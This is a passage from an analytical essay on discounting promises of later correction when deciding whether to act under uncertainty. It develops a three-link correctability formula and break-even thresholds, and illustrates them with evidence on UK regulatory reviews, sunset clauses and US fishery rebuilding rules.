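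DiGiovanni discusses a better candidate for such a record. The writer Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who wanted to improve the future and could not have foreseen most of what happened next, but would probably have done well by promoting peace and careful reflection. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence that the same aims are good today. The main influences on human welfare over those two centuries on one planet were economic, social and biological, and people partly understood them. The effects that dominate his calculation are much further off and may depend on things with no precedent, such as the settlement of space.

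Chappell and DiGiovanni can therefore agree about the closed street. A council that cares about the next ten years of trade and traffic will see almost all the effects that matter to it, and can use correctability in place of a precise probability if the possible harm is also limited. For a donor who counts every effect until the end of time, the case for correction depends on whether the visible effects are evidence about the rest. Waiting doesn't remove this difficulty, because its effects will be just as hard to see.

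## How much to discount a promise of correction

For actions like the street closure, people can estimate how much of the harm a later correction would prevent. The rule below combines ideas from the earlier sections and is not an established formula. The numbers in its examples are made up.

### Three links

A correction prevents harm only if someone notices the harm, someone acts on it, and the change works. Correctability, c, is therefore

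c = (chance that someone notices) × (chance that someone then acts) × (share of the remaining harm that the change removes).

Each figure assumes that the action is bad and that the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, an agency's chance of acting is its chance of acting on a harm it has already noticed.

If all three figures are 0.9, their product, c, is 0.73, and if all are 0.8, it is 0.51. Someone who is fairly confident about every step may therefore expect to prevent only half of the remaining harm. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so an agency that acts on 30% of the harms it notices has a correctability of at most 0.3, however good its monitoring is. The nine questions that Williams, Szaro and Shapiro set for adaptive management are stricter, since a single "no" counts against using the method.

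"Remaining harm" here means the harm still to come when the correction takes effect. Earlier examples measured correctability from the start of the action, so harm done during the lag lowered correctability. Keeping the lag separate makes it easier to see how much a faster correction helps.

### The break-even point

Suppose an action lasts n periods and is equally likely to be good, gaining 10 per period, or bad, losing 15 per period. A correction takes effect after L periods and removes a share c of the harm from then on. If people can learn only by acting, the alternative is never to act, which is worth zero.

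1. If the action is good, it gains 10n.
2. If it is bad, it loses 15 in each of the first L periods and 15(1 − c) in each of the other n − L. The total loss is 15[n − c(n − L)].
3. Since the odds are equal, acting is better than never acting if 10n > 15[n − c(n − L)].
4. Rearranging gives

c > 1 / (3(1 − L/n)).

Without correction, the loss in the bad case is 15n. Correction has to reduce that to below 10n, a cut of more than one third, and the longer it takes, the less of the loss it can prevent.

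More generally, if the action gains g per period when good, loses h when bad, and has a probability p of being bad, the condition is

c > [1 − (1 − p)g / (ph)] / (1 − L/n).

The table gives the break-even value of c for ten periods, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 15.

| Lag | 50% chance that the action is bad | 60% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 3 periods | 0.48 | 0.79 | Out of reach |
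| 5 periods | 0.67 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 7 periods | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The speed of a correction can matter more than its reliability. At even odds, an action with three links that are each 0.8 reliable and a lag of one period is worth 9.6 on average, compared with only 2.3 for an action with three links that are each 0.9 reliable and a lag of five periods.

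False alarms raise the break-even figure. At even odds, it rises from 0.37 to 0.44 if people would also mistakenly stop one good action in ten after the first period.

The result changes if people who wait get the same news at the same time and can still start then. At even odds, acting loses an average of 2.5 in each of the first L periods. After that, someone who waited can still collect the gains if the news is good, and avoids all the harm if it is bad. If the news is conclusive, waiting is better by

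2.5L + 7.5(1 − c)(n − L).

This is positive even when c is 1, so waiting is always better in this example. Acting can be better if the action is more likely to be good. With a 70% chance of that, ten periods and a lag of one, acting is better if c is above 0.94.

### Working backwards

Under deep uncertainty, people may be unable to estimate c directly, but they can still work out how high it would have to be to justify acting, using the highest credible chance of harm, the largest credible loss and the longest credible lag. They can then look for evidence that c is higher than this threshold.

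Showing that a promise falls short is often easier than showing that it is good enough. If the break-even figure is 0.67, every link has to be above 0.67, and three equal links would each have to be above 0.87. Good evidence that an agency acts on only half of the harms it notices is therefore enough to show that the promise falls short, without estimates of the other two links.

The evidence should come from cases where the action turned out badly, because of the selection problem described earlier. It should also include actual delays. More than half of the confirmatory trials that had come due for American drugs were late, so using the official deadlines would have underestimated the lag.

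Working backwards still requires a limit on the harm. With equal odds, ten periods and a one-period lag, even a perfect correction is not enough if the bad case could lose more than 100 per period, because the loss in the first period could exceed ten periods of gains.

### How large the first step can be

When people can't show that c is high enough for full-scale action, they may still be able to act on a smaller scale. If the harm is steady and proportional to scale, the limit is

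largest scale = tolerable loss / (harm per unit per period × lag).

Suppose a health service wants to try a new booking system. It can tolerate a loss of £2 million. In the worst credible case, each clinic using the system would lose £50,000 a month, and it would take eight months to notice the problem, make a decision and restore the old system. The service should start with no more than

2,000,000 / (50,000 × 8) = 5 clinics.

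If the monthly loss doubled every four months, each clinic would lose about £870,000 in eight months instead of £400,000, and the limit would fall to two clinics. If a harm continues after the action stops, the calculation has to include each unit's losses until the harm ends. The service can add clinics as results come in, much as a regulator raises the speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, but it should wait a full eight months after each increase.

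The limit protects the service only if the correction happens. If nobody restores the old system, losses at five clinics will pass £2 million in the ninth month and keep growing.

A trial can also be too small to reveal the harm. Suppose a drug causes a rare and distinctive illness. A trial expected to cause one case on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, its organisers must accept an average of three cases. If they can tolerate an average of only one, no trial of this kind is both safe enough and informative enough, and they need another way to learn about the harm.

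### What makes the promise credible

Much of what makes correction likely is visible before anyone acts.

| What has to happen | What an outsider can check in advance |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Monitoring has already begun, and its funding will outlast the expected lag |
| Someone acts | A written trigger says which result requires a change, and a named official has the legal power to stop the action |
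| The action ends even if nobody decides | It expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it |
| The change works | Someone has carried out the reversal on a small scale and timed it |

Many British regulations carry a weaker promise than correction: a legal duty to publish a review within five years, with no consequence for missing the deadline. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, report that departments complete fewer than 40% of these reviews on time. They attribute the delays to the lack of political reward, competing priorities and a fear of exposing past failures. Even after a review, governments often fail to change the regulation in response.

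The environment department, Defra, had one of the worst records. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reports that Defra had to carry out 56 reviews of environmental laws, and that all 49 of those already due were missing or late.

Suppose a regulation lasts ten years, with the gains, losses and even odds of the earlier example, and only the five-year review can reveal a problem. If 40% of reviews come on time and the rest two years late, correction can prevent at most

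0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%

of the total harm, just above the one third needed. That assumes every review finds the problem and leads to a complete remedy. If departments act on 90% of the findings and each change removes 90% of the remaining harm, the figure falls to 31%, and the regulation is no longer worth introducing.

Public pressure seems to help. In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), the official body that scrutinises these reviews, published a league table of departments. The committee counted 85 overdue reviews and obtained promises to clear many of them, some with dates (RPC 2025). By December the total had fallen to 47, and Defra had only one left. But the total was still 47 the following May, partly because new reviews had become overdue, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The energy department had missed two of its own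 deadlines. Gibson, who chairs the committee, has a stake in the subject, but the counts are public.

Australia completes close to 100% of the reviews it requires, according to Gibson and Kenche. It requires them for fewer regulations and publishes lists of reviews still due, and the Prime Minister puts pressure on ministers who are late. The comparison suggests that a legal duty achieves little unless someone powerful enforces it.

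### Expiry by default

A sunset clause ends a law, rule or agency on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Under the British system, by contrast, the measure stays in place if no one acts.

In Australia, most rules that the government makes under powers granted by parliament expire about ten years after registration, though agencies can ask for a deferral (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Sunsetting of legislative instruments*, 2025). Thousands of rules began to expire in April 2015, and the government responded to the workload by letting agencies assess their own rules if they planned to renew them without significant change (Office of Impact Analysis guidance, 2021). Expiry forces someone to decide whether to keep a rule, but the decision may rest on a fairly light review.

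American states apply sunset reviews to whole agencies. *There Goes the Sun* (2026), from the Knee Regulatory Research Center, reports that a Texas commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and that the legislature adopted many of its recommendations. The Mercatus Center describes how legislators also use the threat of closure to influence agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor. This influence may make legislators more eager to hold reviews, though not necessarily to look for harm.

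Evidence is mixed on how often temporary measures expire. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes most sunset laws from the American movement of the 1970s as "simply rubber-stamped for extension". But in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that most of the Israeli temporary laws in the study had expired. The same study casts doubt on the idea that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and improve regulation, so a law can expire on schedule without anyone having learned whether it worked.

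The largest claims for sunset laws come from a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, summarised in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group. Using about 60 years of data, they associate American states' adoption of these laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That would mean about 2.4% of extra growth a year, which is far too much to attribute to reviews of state agencies. The estimate shrinks considerably when they leave out states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states show losses. More plausibly, they find that the gains taper off after about five years, perhaps because the early reviews deal with the worst agencies and the rest learn how to survive. They also conclude that the threat of expiry has to be real.

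People judge a measure more favorably once it exists. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Israelis about a policy allowing interrogators to use physical force on terrorism suspects. As a new proposal, 59% approved of it, but when it was already in place, 75% wanted to extend it, although nobody had told them whether it worked. A policy that had lasted six months got almost as much support as one that had lasted five years. Some participants may have taken the proposal to extend the policy as a sign that it had worked, and the result may not hold for policies on other subjects. Still, a renewal vote is probably not the fresh decision that supporters of sunset clauses hope for.

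People can also be more willing to accept a measure if it is set to expire. In the same experiments, about one in ten of those who refused the policy as proposed accepted it for a shorter time. Temporary measures were not clearly more popular when people saw only one option, but when they could choose, 44% picked a temporary version, 18% a permanent one and 39% neither. Underhill and Ayres (2022) cite evidence that laws with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. A government that uses such clauses may therefore take more risky actions, and then find them harder to end than it expected.

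In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) concludes that temporary laws have political dangers but are useful in certain well-defined areas. By the product rule, expiry helps most where inertia is the main obstacle and ending the measure also ends the harm. It helps much less where a powerful group wants renewal. It can also end good measures that nobody remembers to renew, which is a form of false alarm.

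### Automatic triggers

The best evidence for a binding trigger comes from American fisheries. Since 1996, federal law has required managers to reduce fishing when a fish stock falls below a threshold, often half the size that would give the largest sustainable catch. Their plan must have at least a 50% chance of rebuilding the stock within ten years, or longer if its biology requires it.

*Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) compares 49 American stocks covered by this rule with European stocks that had also become depleted. The European Union adopted a similar rule only in 2013. Six to ten years after falling below the threshold, the American stocks were on average 52% larger than if they had followed the European pattern. The standard error implies a range of roughly 16% to 100%. Before the American rule existed, stocks that fell below the threshold shrank by about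 another 45%.

The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the two fishing industries could explain part of the gap. But the American and European stocks followed similar paths before they crossed the threshold, and the researchers found no sign that better conditions in American waters explained the recovery. Rebuilding also seems to have paid off financially for at least 69% of the stocks that recovered fully, though that figure leaves out the stocks that did not.

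The trigger mainly affects the second link, the chance that someone acts. In 1989 a Canadian minister could set the cod quota at nearly twice the level scientists advised. American managers still decide how to rebuild a stock, but the law requires them to have a plan. Fisheries are a favourable case, because scientists already survey the fish, boats can stop fishing and the survivors breed. Even so, the gains took about five years to become clear. A trigger would do less for a harm that nobody measures, or one that continues after people stop the activity that caused it.

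### Second chances, shared failures and the cost of waiting

The product rule may seem too pessimistic, because people who miss a harm once can notice it later. Suppose a ten-period action has reviews after periods 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each has a 40% chance of catching a harm that the earlier ones missed. If people always stop the harm completely once a review catches it, the first review alone would prevent 32% of the total harm on average. All four would prevent 54%, well above the one third needed in the earlier example. The four reviews have an 87% chance of catching the harm, but later discoveries leave less of it to prevent.

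This improvement assumes that reviews miss harms by chance. Suppose instead that 40% of harms show up in the figures the reviewers collect and the other 60% never do. The first review still catches 40% of the harms, but the next three catch nothing more, so all four together still prevent only 32% of the total. An independent survey or an open channel for complaints would probably add more than another review of the same data.

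Shared causes can affect all three links at once. Frank and Oremus describe this in New England, where critics considered stock assessments inaccurate, boats often exceeded their catch limits, and many fishers distrusted the managers. Between 2006 and 2016, three quarters of the breaches there involved fish stocks that were depleted or still rebuilding.

General averages can make a promise of correction look more or less reliable than it is. Suppose half of all agencies have three links at 0.9 and the other half have three at 0.3. Each link averages 0.6, and multiplying the three averages gives a correctability of 0.22. The true average is 0.38, because the strong links occur together. But the good agencies have a correctability of 0.73 and the bad ones 0.03, so people need evidence about the agency making the promise.

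The calculation can also include the risk that waiting does permanent damage, as it did to the Christmas Island bat, so the rule need not be biased towards waiting. Take the example with even odds, ten periods, a lag of one period and conclusive news for those who wait. Waiting is worth 45, while acting with three links in the correction process, each 90% reliable, is worth about 24. Acting becomes the better choice if the chance of losing the opportunity during the wait exceeds 46%. With perfect correction, acting is worth 42.5, and the threshold falls to about 6%.

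"We can always act later" is also a promise of correction, and it depends on the same three links. Someone has to notice that waiting is doing harm, someone has to decide to act, and the action has to still work by then. With the bat, people noticed the harm, but no one decided to act in time.
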